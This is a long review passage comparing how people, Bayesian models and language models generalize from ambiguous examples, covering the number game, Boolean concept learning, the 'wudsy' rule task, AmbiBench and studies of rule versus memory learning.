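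After 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives multiples of 6 a posterior probability of 0.53 and even numbers 0.05. The size principle accounts for this difference. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 16 multiples of 6, so two examples favour multiples of 6 by a factor of (50/16)², or about 10. People mostly overlooked multiples of 6 or found them less convincing, and their answers were closer to "even numbers". Across the dataset, the trained network gave more weight to even numbers, odd numbers and numbers with the same last digit than the Bayesian model did.

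People might favour even numbers because they find the rule natural, which would be an effect of the prior, or because they discount the size principle. Lake and colleagues tested the first explanation by fitting a separate prior for each of the 5,084 rules, but the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also let the likelihoods vary freely, it reached 0.78. This suggests that the likelihood is the main problem, though the more flexible version has over half a million parameters, which may have improved the fit in other ways.

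A language model's distance from the Bayesian model is therefore an imperfect measure of its distance from people. A language model that preferred "even numbers" after 66 and 78 would seem less rational by the Bayesian standard but would be closer to how the participants answered.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested Llama-3-8B, which had answered yes to 85% of Padmanabhan and colleagues' plain questions. In Bazigaran and Sohn's version, it again often gave nearly all numbers very high ratings, though for some example sets it accepted none. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, behaved more like o1-mini and rarely accepted numbers other than the examples. Language models of that period had no general tendency to accept too many or too few numbers.

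Always taking a model's most probable answer can magnify a slight preference. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% for every number will say yes to all 100 numbers at a temperature of 0, where it always gives its most probable answer, but to only about 55 if its answers are sampled according to those probabilities. Llama-3-8B accepted nearly everything most often at a temperature of 0, and less often as the temperature rose. Padmanabhan and colleagues always took the most probable answer, so their results could not show whether a model was certain or nearly undecided.

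The two studies' scoring methods would also give different results for the same answers. If a model accepts only the examples, the F1 comparison always counts it as preferring the smallest fitting rule. In the other study, its divergence from people's answers would be large, because people generalize even from one number. A model like o1-mini could therefore seem very sensitive to suspicious coincidences in one study and barely able to generalize in the other.

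Padmanabhan and colleagues also left intervals out of their hypothesis space. They used only the 33 mathematical rules and dropped every set that fitted fewer than two of them, which reduced the 255 sets to 146. This makes sense for comparing larger and smaller rules, but it removes sets like {16, 23, 19, 20}, where people rely entirely on distance. GPT-4o's close match with people is therefore little evidence about whether it would generalize to nearby numbers, which Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini did not do.

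### Sizes and digits

A learner that generalizes by distance has to treat numbers of similar size as similar. This is harder to assume of a language model than of a person, because the model learns about numbers as strings of digits in text. For example, 19 and 20 are neighbours but share no digits in the same position, while 19 and 79 differ in only one digit.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked language models to judge the similarity of pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The answers reflected both the numerical distance between the two numbers and how many edits it takes to turn one string of digits into the other. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found a stronger effect of written form in embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. In 19 of 24 such models, similarity between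 numbers followed their written form more closely than their size.

Neither study used the number game, and embedding models do not answer questions as chatbots do. But a mixed measure of similarity could help explain why some models show little or no gradient around the examples. People also attend to digits. Lake and colleagues found that people rely on last digits more than the Bayesian model does. After seeing 8, 80 and 48, people also accepted all the numbers in the 80s. Even the network trained on human answers failed to predict this.

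### Models from 2026

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the number game among 258 psychology experiments and tests 50 models, the newest from April 2026. It singles out one question as a clear mismatch between people and models. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought the program was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

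Wu and colleagues interpret this as the models committing to the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties. Hedging alone doesn't explain people's low figure for 41, because 41 is both odd and close to 39. With the prior from Tenenbaum's later paper, the Bayesian model gives "odd" a posterior of about 0.27 and spreads the other 0.73 over intervals, most of which extend as far as 41, so the probability that 41 belongs is about 0.80. The three language models agree with the Bayesian model on this question, but people do not.

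People may have been grouping numbers by tens. The number 41 is just outside the thirties, and Tenenbaum's participants had also changed their ratings abruptly at some multiples of ten. Chance may have contributed too. The 18% was two people out of 11, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and Wu and colleagues chose the question by searching for large gaps between models and people. They describe such cases as illustrative rather than representative.

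Other questions about the same examples would separate the explanations better. The number 40 is even but close to the examples, while 91 is odd but far from them. The Bayesian model gives 40 a probability of about 0.62 and 91 a probability of about 0.27. A learner who had settled on "odd" would reject 40 and accept 91, whereas one thinking of the teens and thirties would reject both.

Newer models seem to have become more like people but still differ from them considerably. Across all the text experiments, the best model's average answers had an R² of 0.59 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.93 between groups of people. Answers also varied less between repeated runs of a model than between people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 10%.

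Models can predict more of this variation than their own answers show. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how a group of people would answer, rather than to answer as one participant, its median divergence from people on the text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11. A model that always answers "yes, because they are all odd" may still predict that many people would say no. These figures cover many kinds of experiment, so they do not show how well Gemini would predict people's answers in the number game.

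## Logical rules learned by people, Bayesian models and language models

The number game shows which rules people prefer, but not why. People might favour "even numbers" because the rule is simple, or because they have heard the phrase since primary school. To study simplicity by itself, psychologists use objects that differ in a few features, such as size and shape, and rules that combine those features with "and", "or" and "not". They can then measure each rule's length and test whether people find shorter rules easier to learn.

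### The order of difficulty

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used objects with three features, each with two possible values. That gives eight objects and 70 ways to choose four of them as a category, but these categories fall into only six logical types. For example, "squares" and "large objects" belong to the same type because each depends on a single feature.

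*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a later replication in which 40 people learned each type. The objects were squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines inside. Participants sorted them into two categories, with feedback, until they made no errors in four consecutive blocks of eight trials or reached 400 trials. The table uses these objects to illustrate the six types.

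| Type | Objects in the category | Length of Feldman's formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | Solid objects | 1 |
| II | Solid squares and dotted triangles | 4 |
| III | Solid objects except the small triangle, plus the small dotted square | 6 |
| IV | Solid objects except the small triangle, plus the large dotted square | 6 |
| V | Solid objects except the small triangle, plus the small dotted triangle | 6 |
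| VI | Objects with one or all three of these features: solid, square, large | 10 |

In the original experiment, people found type I easiest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Nobody had a simple explanation for this order until *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) compared it with the length of the shortest logical formula for each type, measured by how many times the formula mentions a feature. Type II, for example, is "solid and square, or dotted and triangle", which has four mentions. Listing all four objects in full would take twelve, and type VI can hardly be shortened from that.

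Formula length matches difficulty less exactly than Feldman's figures suggest. He shortened the formulas with approximate methods, and the one for type III is not the shortest. "Large and solid, or small and square" picks out the same four objects with four feature mentions instead of six. Type IV needs only five, because it covers the objects with at least two of the features solid, square and large. The shortest formulas for types I to VI therefore have lengths of 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III are tied, although people find type II easier. Difficulty may also depend on how many features people have to track, which is two for type II and three for type III.

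Feldman also tested 41 types of rule with three or four features, using pictures of imaginary amoebas. People did worse as the rules' formulas got longer, and better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples" and the larger group "not examples". Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The labeling effect also accounts for the older finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". Both rules mention two features, but "and" covers one of the four possible combinations and "or" covers three.

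Feldman's participants saw every amoeba with its label before the test, so only one extension fitted what they had seen. The experiment therefore measured how easily people learn and remember a rule, not which rule they choose when several fit the examples.

### From short formulas to a prior

A Bayesian model can connect the two by giving shorter rules a higher prior. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built such a model, in which the learner forms rules using "and", "or" and "not". (Lead author Noah Goodman is a cognitive scientist, not the philosopher who invented "grue".) Psychologists call the set of basic concepts and the ways of combining them a language of thought.

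Suppose a learner has seen a green circle and a blue triangle that belong to a category, and a yellow rectangle that does not. "Circle or blue" fits all three objects. So does "circle or blue, but not both", which logicians call exclusive or. The two rules disagree only about blue circles. In a language with only "and", "or" and "not", the second rule becomes "circle and not blue, or blue and not circle", which has four feature words instead of two. If each extra feature word makes a rule ten times less plausible, the simpler rule starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour.

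The size principle would favor the exclusive rule, which covers fewer objects, but it doesn't apply under weak sampling. The three examples then leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the inclusive rule, so the learner puts the probability that a blue circle belongs at about 0.99.

Now suppose a blue circle is labeled as not belonging. If labels always followed the rule, this would eliminate "circle or blue". But Bayesian models of these experiments usually allow for some error. With a 5% chance that a label contradicts the true rule, the new label is 19 times as likely under the exclusive rule, but the simpler rule is still about 5 times as probable overall. A second blue circle with the same label makes the exclusive rule nearly 4 times as probable as the simpler one.

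The initial odds of 100 to 1 depend on the choice of language. If "exclusive or" is a basic concept, both rules are equally short and the odds start even. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, recognize this as a version of the grue problem and use it to study which concepts are basic for people. If people find "circle or blue" easier than the exclusive rule, that is evidence that "exclusive or" is not basic for them. They compared many candidate languages with people's answers and concluded that people use a rich set of logical operations, including "every" and "some" applied to objects.

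The choice of language can greatly change how many symbols it takes to describe a category. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews work on the 65,536 categories that four two-valued features can define. A language with nine logical operations can express all of them in at most eight symbols each, but with only "or" and "not", some take 35. Inferring the language from behaviour is also difficult. In simulations that Szymanik published with Fausto Carcassi in 2023, this method recovered the true language from learning data in well under 1% of the experiments. It succeeded mainly when the language had few operations and the learner strongly preferred simple rules. This is a reason for caution about any single list of basic concepts, including the one from 2016.

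### The "wudsy" task

Piantadosi and colleagues tested 1,596 people on a total of 112 rules, and later researchers have given the same task to language models. Participants learn an alien word, such as "wudsy". They see a set of one to five objects that vary in size (small, medium or large), color (green, blue or yellow) and shape (circle, triangle or rectangle). They pick the ones they think are wudsy, learn the right answers and move on to the next set. Each rule has 25 sets, or about 75 objects.

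Thirty-four of the rules, such as "circle or blue" and its exclusive version, depend only on the object's own features. The other 78 also use quantifiers, which refer to other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" and "same colour as another object". Under these rules, the same small blue circle can be wudsy in one set but not in another.

The task is useful for comparing learners because it records every guess. Two learners may reach the same correct rule after following different wrong ones, and their errors on the early sets can show that difference.

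### Models that were as accurate as people

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) described the objects in text, such as "medium blue rectangle", and gave the task to ten language models. In the prompt, each new set came after all the earlier sets and their correct labels. The table shows how often people and some of these models labelled objects correctly in the last quarter of the task.

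| Learner | Rules without quantifiers | Rules with quantifiers | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.932 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.969 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.953 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 | 0.987 | 0.737 | 0.813 |
| People, first 14 sets only | 0.900 | 0.753 | 0.798 |
| GPT-2, first 14 sets only | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.707 |

Gemma-7B, a small base model from Google, was about as accurate as people overall. It scored in the bottom quarter of human scores on 12.5% of the rules, compared with 17% for GPT-4 and about 18% for the scores of randomly chosen participants. Loo and colleagues note that the human average is fairly easy to match, because on many rules a few people did very badly and pulled it down.

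In the table, GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, came within about four percentage points of people on quantifier rules when both had seen only 14 sets, the most it could read. It scored about the same on the simpler rules, so it may have learned little more than how often each label comes up. Similar accuracy on quantifier rules is therefore weak evidence that a model and people have learned the same thing. It is much better evidence on the simpler rules, because GPT-2 trailed people by about 20 points there.

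### The rules that GPT-4 stated

In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its current rule before labelling each set. They turned the stated rules into short programs to see what labels each one would produce. For comparison, they took the most probable rule at each step from the Bayesian model of Piantadosi and colleagues.

For the rules without quantifiers, GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rule 96% of the time. This matters because a language model's explanation can be unrelated to how it produced its answer. GPT-4's final rule gave the right label to every object on the list in 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. A random list of 75 objects would leave out one or two of the 27 possible kinds, so a few of these rules might still differ from the true one.

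GPT-4 often gave a longer rule that picked out the same objects as the intended one. For "not circle" it gave "triangle or rectangle", and for "circle or blue" it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)". It had more trouble with exclusive or. For "circle or blue, but not both", it settled on large green circles and medium yellow circles, which accounted for only 71% of the labels.

None of GPT-4's final rules for the quantifier problems was equivalent to the true rule, while the Bayesian model found an equivalent rule in about 23% of these cases. GPT-4's rules used no quantifiers and instead combined features of earlier examples. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4 listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that are not green. This rule accounted for 39% of the labels.

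The Bayesian model had two advantages over GPT-4. Researchers had given it quantifiers and comparisons of size, shape and colour that suited these rules. It also chose from about 45,000 candidate rules that a search had collected from all the lists of objects, including sets the learner had not yet reached. GPT-4 had to come up with its rules from the examples in the prompt, though the instructions mentioned that a rule might depend on the other objects.

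It is not known how people would compare. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe their rules, but these descriptions were usually much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be applying. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also patch together lists of features instead of using quantifiers. That would help explain why the Bayesian model fits people less well on these problems, but nobody has shown that people do this.

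### The disagreement over GPT-4

Ellis had earlier given GPT-4 the same task and found it clearly less accurate than people. Ellis's system, which used GPT-4 only to propose rules and Bayes' rule to weigh them, came within 3% of human accuracy. Ellis concluded that a language model by itself is not an effective inductive reasoner. Loo and colleagues found GPT-4 as accurate as people on the simpler rules, so the difference between the two results seems to need explaining.

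The prompts differed in several ways. Ellis asked for a one-word answer about a single object, listed earlier positive and negative examples separately, and began the prompt with three sample rules. Loo and colleagues asked for labels for a whole set of objects, listed each earlier object beside its label, presented the earlier labels as GPT-4's own replies, and gave no sample rules. Either the layout or the sample rules could have affected the answers, but neither study varied them one at a time.

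OpenAI may also have changed the model. Loo and colleagues collected their data in April 2024 and repeated the test in March 2025 using the same version name. Accuracy in the last quarter was still 0.987 for the simpler rules but had dropped from 0.737 to 0.693 for those with quantifiers. They attribute the drop to unannounced changes by OpenAI, but they had also changed the instructions to ask GPT-4 to describe its best guess at the rule before labelling. A similar request in the second experiment of 2024 had lowered accuracy on quantifier rules to 0.687, so the new prompt may account for some or all of the drop. However, the 2024 request had also lowered accuracy on the simpler rules, which did not happen in 2025.

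The two studies' results are more similar on whether GPT-4 makes the same mistakes as people. The R² between its answers and people's was about 0.42 in Ellis's study and 0.48 in the 2025 test. So even when GPT-4 was as accurate as people on the simpler rules, its answers across the whole task correlated only moderately with theirs.

### Tuning a model on people's answers

Loo and colleagues then tried to make a model answer more like people by training it further, which is called tuning. They chose Gemma-7B because its weights are public. Each rule had two lists of objects, which different people had worked through. They tuned about 2% of the model's weights to reproduce the share of people who said yes to each object on the first list, then tested the model on the second. This made the comparison with the Bayesian model fairer, because that model's settings had also been fitted to people's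 answers on the first list.

After tuning, Gemma-7B explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers on the second list. With about 22 people per list, the noise ceiling would be about 93%, assuming the same spread of opinion as in the earlier example with 11 answers. The tuned model also fitted people's answers significantly better than the Bayesian model did.

To check whether the first copy's fit came only from getting better at the task, the researchers tuned another copy of Gemma-7B on the correct labels instead. Its accuracy in the last quarter was 0.927, well above people's 0.835, but it explained only 57.6% of the variance in their answers. Much of the first copy's fit therefore came from learning the errors people make.

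The tuned model's accuracy rose and fell at many of the same points as people's. Accuracy often drops when a new object contradicts the best rule so far. On most of the rules that the tuned model learned, its learning curve closely matched people's. The Bayesian model's accuracy often changed differently from people's on the way to the right rule, and it learned some rules that people never did. The tuned model clearly failed on some rules, such as "same colour as another object", where it stayed near chance while people and the Bayesian model became highly accurate.

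A model could achieve a good fit by memorizing how people respond to each of the 112 rules. Loo and colleagues therefore tuned another copy on 92 rules and tested it on the remaining 20. It fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112 did. But the 20 rules shared parts with the 92. For example, "circle or not blue, but not both" might be among the 20 while "circle or blue, but not both" was among the 92.

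Two rules from Ellis's study were a harder test because they depend on which colour is most or least common in a set. The 16 people in Ellis's small experiment learned them within about three sets. The Bayesian model could not express either rule with its basic concepts. On these rules, the tuned Gemma-7B behaved almost exactly like the untuned version. Adding the rule about the least common colour to the tuning data raised R² on the other rule only from 0 to 0.22.

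### Does a close fit mean a shared mechanism?

Loo and colleagues conclude that tuned language models carry out computations similar to those of human learners. They note that psychologists drew the same kind of conclusion when Bayesian models fitted people's behavior well. That argument was never strong for Bayesian models either, because very different languages of thought can produce much the same learning data.

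A learner's final labels cannot show which of two rules it used if both pick out the same objects, as "not a circle" and "a triangle or a rectangle" do when those are the only three shapes. The learner's earlier guesses provide more information, because a learner who finds "not" easy should reach "not a circle" sooner. But a difference in memory, or in willingness to drop a rule after one contradiction, could produce a similar learning curve.

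Tuning adds a further difficulty, because the model has learned from the kind of answers it later has to predict. The copy tuned on correct labels shows that practice at the task is not enough to produce the fit, but it does not show that the model learns the way people do. A flexible network can learn to imitate quite different learners, as Lake and colleagues' network did in the number game. A useful control would be to tune Gemma-7B on the answers of an artificial learner with preferences that people do not have, such as one that tries exclusive "or" before plain "or". If the model matched that learner just as well, its fit to people would be little evidence of a shared mechanism.

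Loo and colleagues also argue that a language model is not just another way of running the Bayesian model, because it fits people better and outputs different rules. But the better fit came from a tuned Gemma-7B, and the different rules came from GPT-4. Nobody knows what rules the tuned Gemma-7B would have output or whether its labels would have followed them. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't show whether the difference comes from the basic concepts, the way of weighing rules or both. They suggest examining the model's internal workings to find out.

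Tuned models are still useful for prediction. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) found that a language model tuned on people's choices could describe their behaviour better than traditional psychological models, and Centaur later extended the approach to many more experiments. Such a model can show how much regularity in people's answers a theory has to explain. The untuned models are better evidence of what can be learned from text alone, but they fitted people's answers much less well.

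### Do language models prefer simple rules?

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether in-context learning becomes harder as rules get longer, as Feldman had found for people. The prompts used an invented word, "bnik", for a hidden rule about quantities. A prompt might state that there are 15 apples, that Alice has 10 of them and that she therefore has bnik of the apples. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to judge whether a new case fit the rule.

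The rules contained one to five operations. For example, "less than 5" has one, and "between 5 and 10" has three. As the rules grew from one operation to five, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. The other two models showed the same trend. The correlations between number of operations and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages. The study used a single prompt format and did not test people on the same rules.

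Rules of the same length can also differ in how hard they are to learn. In a later thesis, *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested the model K2-65B at five stages of its training. On average, it learned "more than" a given fraction better than "less than" that fraction, although both rules have the same length in Wang's language. Earlier studies had found that people also take longer over "less than" and make more mistakes with it. One explanation is that "less than" contains a hidden "not", which would make it the longer rule. As with exclusive or, the measured complexity depends on which concepts the researcher treats as basic.

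Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose to avoid this choice by measuring how quickly neural networks learn a rule. In their experiments, networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". For a larger collection of such rules, learning speed was more closely related to a property that words like "some" and "most" share across languages than formula length was. The order of difficulty was largely the same for two kinds of network. But networks have their own inductive biases, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that no order of difficulty can hold for every learner and every possible rule. They expect agreement only among fairly general learners on the kinds of concepts that human languages express.

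*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference in terms of compression. Training a network favours the rule that gives the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the data it fails to predict. The Bayesian example with blue circles involves the same trade-off. Odds of 100 to 1 against the exclusive rule add 6.6 bits to its description, and each blue circle that contradicts "circle or blue" adds about 4.2 bits to the simpler rule's total. Two such circles are enough to make the exclusive rule's total shorter. The theory predicts that more data can move a network away from a simple but misleading shortcut, but can sometimes do harm by favouring complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

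Most of these experiments measure how easily a model learns a rule when the examples favour it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested which rule GPT-4 follows when the examples fit two. The examples were labelled strings of zeros and ones. The label was the first digit under the simple rule, and the majority value of three particular digits under the complex one. GPT-4 followed the simple rule when it labelled new strings on which the two rules disagreed. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it used that rule, so it could learn both.

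The experiment compared only one pair of rules, and the simple one used the first digit, which may be easier to notice than the others. Repeating the experiment with a digit from the middle of the string would show how much of the preference was for a short rule rather than an easily noticed position.

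## Choosing between generalizations that fit equally well

A preference for short rules doesn't help a learner choose between "mentions an animal" and "mentions an outdoor location", because the two are about equally short and simple. Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a set of six sorting tasks, around pairs of rules like these. Their study was one of the earliest to compare people and language models directly on ambiguous examples.

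### AmbiBench with two examples

The six tasks form three pairs, and every sentence has both of the features in its pair.

| Features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoor or outdoor location | The researcher is in the museum |
| "He" or "she"; religious or secular leader | He is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio |

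In one test, the learner saw two labelled sentences that differed in two features and then had to label a third. For example, "The student was not in the hotel lobby", which has a negation, was labelled X, and "Lebron James is in the theatre", which has a proper noun, was labelled Y. The third sentence, "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house", has both, so it is X if the label depends on negation and Y if it depends on proper nouns. An instruction above the examples either named the feature or replaced its name with "category withheld".

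Each model labelled 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. Each person labelled only one prompt, because people would have learned from earlier prompts, which models don't remember. This made the conditions more alike for people and models, but it left few human answers to analyse. Across the two versions of the test, 84 people took part, so each feature had at most about nine people per version.

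When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human feedback, did nearly as well. The other models, including base models of similar size, did much worse.

When the instruction did not identify the intended feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. But when the intended feature was negation, every person gave the intended answer, while the models showed no preference for negation.

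### What the negation result shows

The two examples support negation and proper nouns equally, so people's preference for negation must have come from the people themselves. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may be especially noticeable to people. People would probably have misunderstood someone who wrote these examples with proper nouns in mind.

The preference may be weaker than the perfect score suggests. Even if nine out of nine people chose negation, the true share could be as low as about 66%. The proper noun task provides another check, because its prompts look just like negation prompts until the third label appears. People who always followed negation would be right every time on the negation task and wrong every time on the proper noun task. If they were right about half the time on proper nouns, as on the other tasks, then about 75% of them followed negation across the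 two tasks.

A learner can score 50% overall without guessing. A model that always followed location and ignored the subject would score 100% on one task and 0% on the other, which averages 50%. To find a preference, researchers have to count how often the learner follows each feature.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly preferred some features to others. For example, they tended to label a text by whether it was positive or negative rather than by its punctuation. Adding an instruction or using meaningful words as labels could change which feature they used, but strong preferences were sometimes hard to override.

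People may also have been matching a repeated word rather than thinking about negation. All of the negated sentences contain the word "not", while the ten proper names have no word in common. Sentences that express negation without "not", such as "Lebron James is absent from the theatre", would help separate these explanations.

### Up to twenty examples

In another test, the instruction never named the feature, but the learner labelled 20 sentences and could work out the rule from the correct labels. Ninety-six people, 16 for each feature, labelled the sentences one at a time and saw the correct label after each. The models received all 20 sentences in one prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each correct label.

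The two features varied independently, so after the first sentence, each new sentence had a 50% chance of showing which feature mattered. The probability that n sentences still fit both features is 1/2^(n−1), which is 50% after two sentences, about 6% after five and 0.2% after ten.

Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until only one rule fits the examples and then makes no mistakes. This learner would label the next sentence correctly 75% of the time after two examples and 97% after five. A learner could do slightly better by using the fact that, while both rules still fit, they give the same label to half of all new sentences. It would be right 88% of the time after two examples.

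The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly outperformed the participants. People did about as well as two base models, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the fairly small curie. People and models all fell short of the ideal learner.

Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model's performance superhuman, because their participants were only one sample of people and may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. Still, the participants showed no sign of carelessness. Most spent four to eight minutes on the task, and they typically left thoughtful comments.

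The ideal learner also had an advantage, because it considered only the two features in the pair. Participants didn't know which features were possible, so they may have scored lower partly because they had more hypotheses to consider.

A model that labelled sentences well could not always name the rule. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 for the withheld category after all 20 examples, the models sometimes correctly identified the category as religious leaders or proper nouns but struggled with the other features.

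After fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, the base model davinci performed as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on unambiguous versions of the prompts did not help.

### Newer models

No later study seems to have repeated AmbiBench's comparison of people and models, and the models it tested are long out of date. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reused AmbiBench's sentences to test whether models notice that a request is ambiguous. Half of the requests were ambiguous, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-3.5 reached only 38%, mainly because it treated ambiguous requests as clear, and Llama-2-70B reached 63%. These models are old too, and the test did not record which rule they would have followed.

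*AmbiBench* (2026) is a different benchmark with the same name. It has 240 tasks for AI agents that operate mobile phones, so its scores are irrelevant to the sentence tasks.

A current model would probably come close to the ideal learner over 20 examples. The two-example test would still be worth running. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the intended feature from those examples, so the results would show which feature the model follows by default and whether it shares people's preference for negation.

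### Shape or colour, in pictures and in words

A learner's choice of rule can also depend on how the examples are presented. Allen and colleagues tested this with Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, using categories that could depend on either shape or colour. They took new photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours, so the models could not have seen the pictures in training.

In one task, the model chose between "dax" and "fep" for a yellow cube. In another, it was given three objects with the same shape, colour and made-up name, then judged whether the name also applied to an object that matched them only in shape or only in colour. In the last, it picked the odd one out from a set where one object had a unique shape and another had a unique colour.

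In both naming tasks, all three models favoured shape more strongly when given pictures than when given descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini did the same, but Claude favoured shape more strongly when given descriptions. GPT-4o seemed to as well, though that difference could have been due to chance.

Models were also more likely to generalize by shape when the description put shape first ("an object that has shape cube and color red") than when it put colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be treating the order as a hint about which feature matters. A photograph shows an object's colour whether or not it matters, but a writer chooses what to mention and often puts the most useful detail first. People make a similar inference when a teacher chooses the examples of a word, and they apply the word more narrowly as a result.

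Word order might also explain part of the difference between pictures and text. The main comparison used ordinary descriptions that mention colour first, such as "a red cube". Comparing the pictures with descriptions that mention shape first would show how much of the difference remains.

Allen and colleagues also ran a version of Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiment on Gemini 1.5. When the three examples had the same shape but different colours, there was a hint that the model relied more on shape, as expected. When both shape and colour varied, it extended the name surprisingly narrowly, unlike Xu and Tenenbaum's participants. But Gemini's results were noisy, so they are weak evidence of a difference between the model and people.

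Allen and colleagues did not test people, but cite earlier studies as evidence that people prefer shape, so it is unclear whether people would favour shape as strongly on these tasks.

### Rule or memory

A learner can sometimes get the right answer either by applying a rule or by remembering earlier examples. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) studied this choice in 530 people and in small transformers, the type of neural network that language models use.

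Participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. They had to press the correct digit, and they learned the answer after each trial. The ring always included a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was three places clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. Because each picture kept the same digit throughout training, they could also succeed by memorizing the digits of pictures that came up repeatedly.

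The researchers varied how often pictures were repeated over 150 training trials. One group saw a new central picture every time, so only the rule could help. The group at the other extreme saw one picture in 139 trials, another in nine and a third in two, so memory worked almost as well as the rule. The table shows how these two groups, and networks with similar training, did on later tests without feedback, where guessing would give 10%.

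| Learner and training | New pictures, where only the rule works | Training pictures, where only memory works |
|---|---|---|
| People, varied | 86% | 7% |
| People, repetitive | 17% | 97% |
| Networks, varied | About 100% | About 10% |
| Networks, repetitive | About 10% | About 100% |

By the end of training, people's accuracy averaged 86% regardless of how repetitive the training had been, so a researcher could not have told from those scores alone who had found the rule. The result also shows that people do not always look for the most general rule, since most never discovered the rule about the ring when memorizing a few pictures was enough.

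In other trials, the two strategies gave different answers, neither of them wrong. A picture from training appeared in the ring, but the digit three places clockwise was no longer the one it had been paired with. People and networks with varied training mostly followed the rule, while those with repetitive training mostly relied on memory. The switch came at about the same degree of repetition in people and networks. A preregistered replication with 120 new participants confirmed the main results for people.

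When the researchers mixed varied and repetitive trials in equal numbers, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 networks acquired both strategies, doing well on both tests.

The order of training affected people and networks differently. People who had the varied trials first applied the rule better than people who had the repetitive trials first, and the two groups remembered the pictures equally well. The networks did not benefit from either order, and they lost the first strategy as they learned the second.

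To see how learners applied the rule, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield blurred the display and let 40 people uncover small parts of it with a mouse. People with varied training typically found the copy of the central picture in the ring and then moved three places clockwise. A network that had learned the rule also matched the central picture and linked it to its digit, but it linked every picture in the ring to a digit at once. The researchers caution that these similarities do not mean that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

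### What small networks can show about large ones

Researchers can study the effect of training data directly in small networks. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield chose every training example and trained 30 networks at each level of repetition, so they could show that repetition alone is enough to make a transformer rely on memory instead of a rule. Running such an experiment with a large language model would be extremely expensive.

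The main network had only two layers and no earlier training. It learned from 640,000 trials, while people had 150 trials and a lifetime of experience with pictures, numbers and puzzles. A large language model has also learned a great deal before it is given a new task. The researchers found the same trade-off in networks with up to ten layers, but they warn that greater scale and earlier training could change how a model chooses between strategies.

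The small networks also stored their memories in their weights, which a user's examples do not change. For someone writing a prompt, it matters more whether a language model copies the most similar example or works out the answer from everything in the prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 released language models in *From Copying to Composition*.

Their prompts defined endings for made-up words. In one, "big" added "-or", "one" added "-um" and "many" added "-nak". The prompt gave "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", and the task was to form "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Unlike the AmbiBench examples, this prompt has a correct answer.

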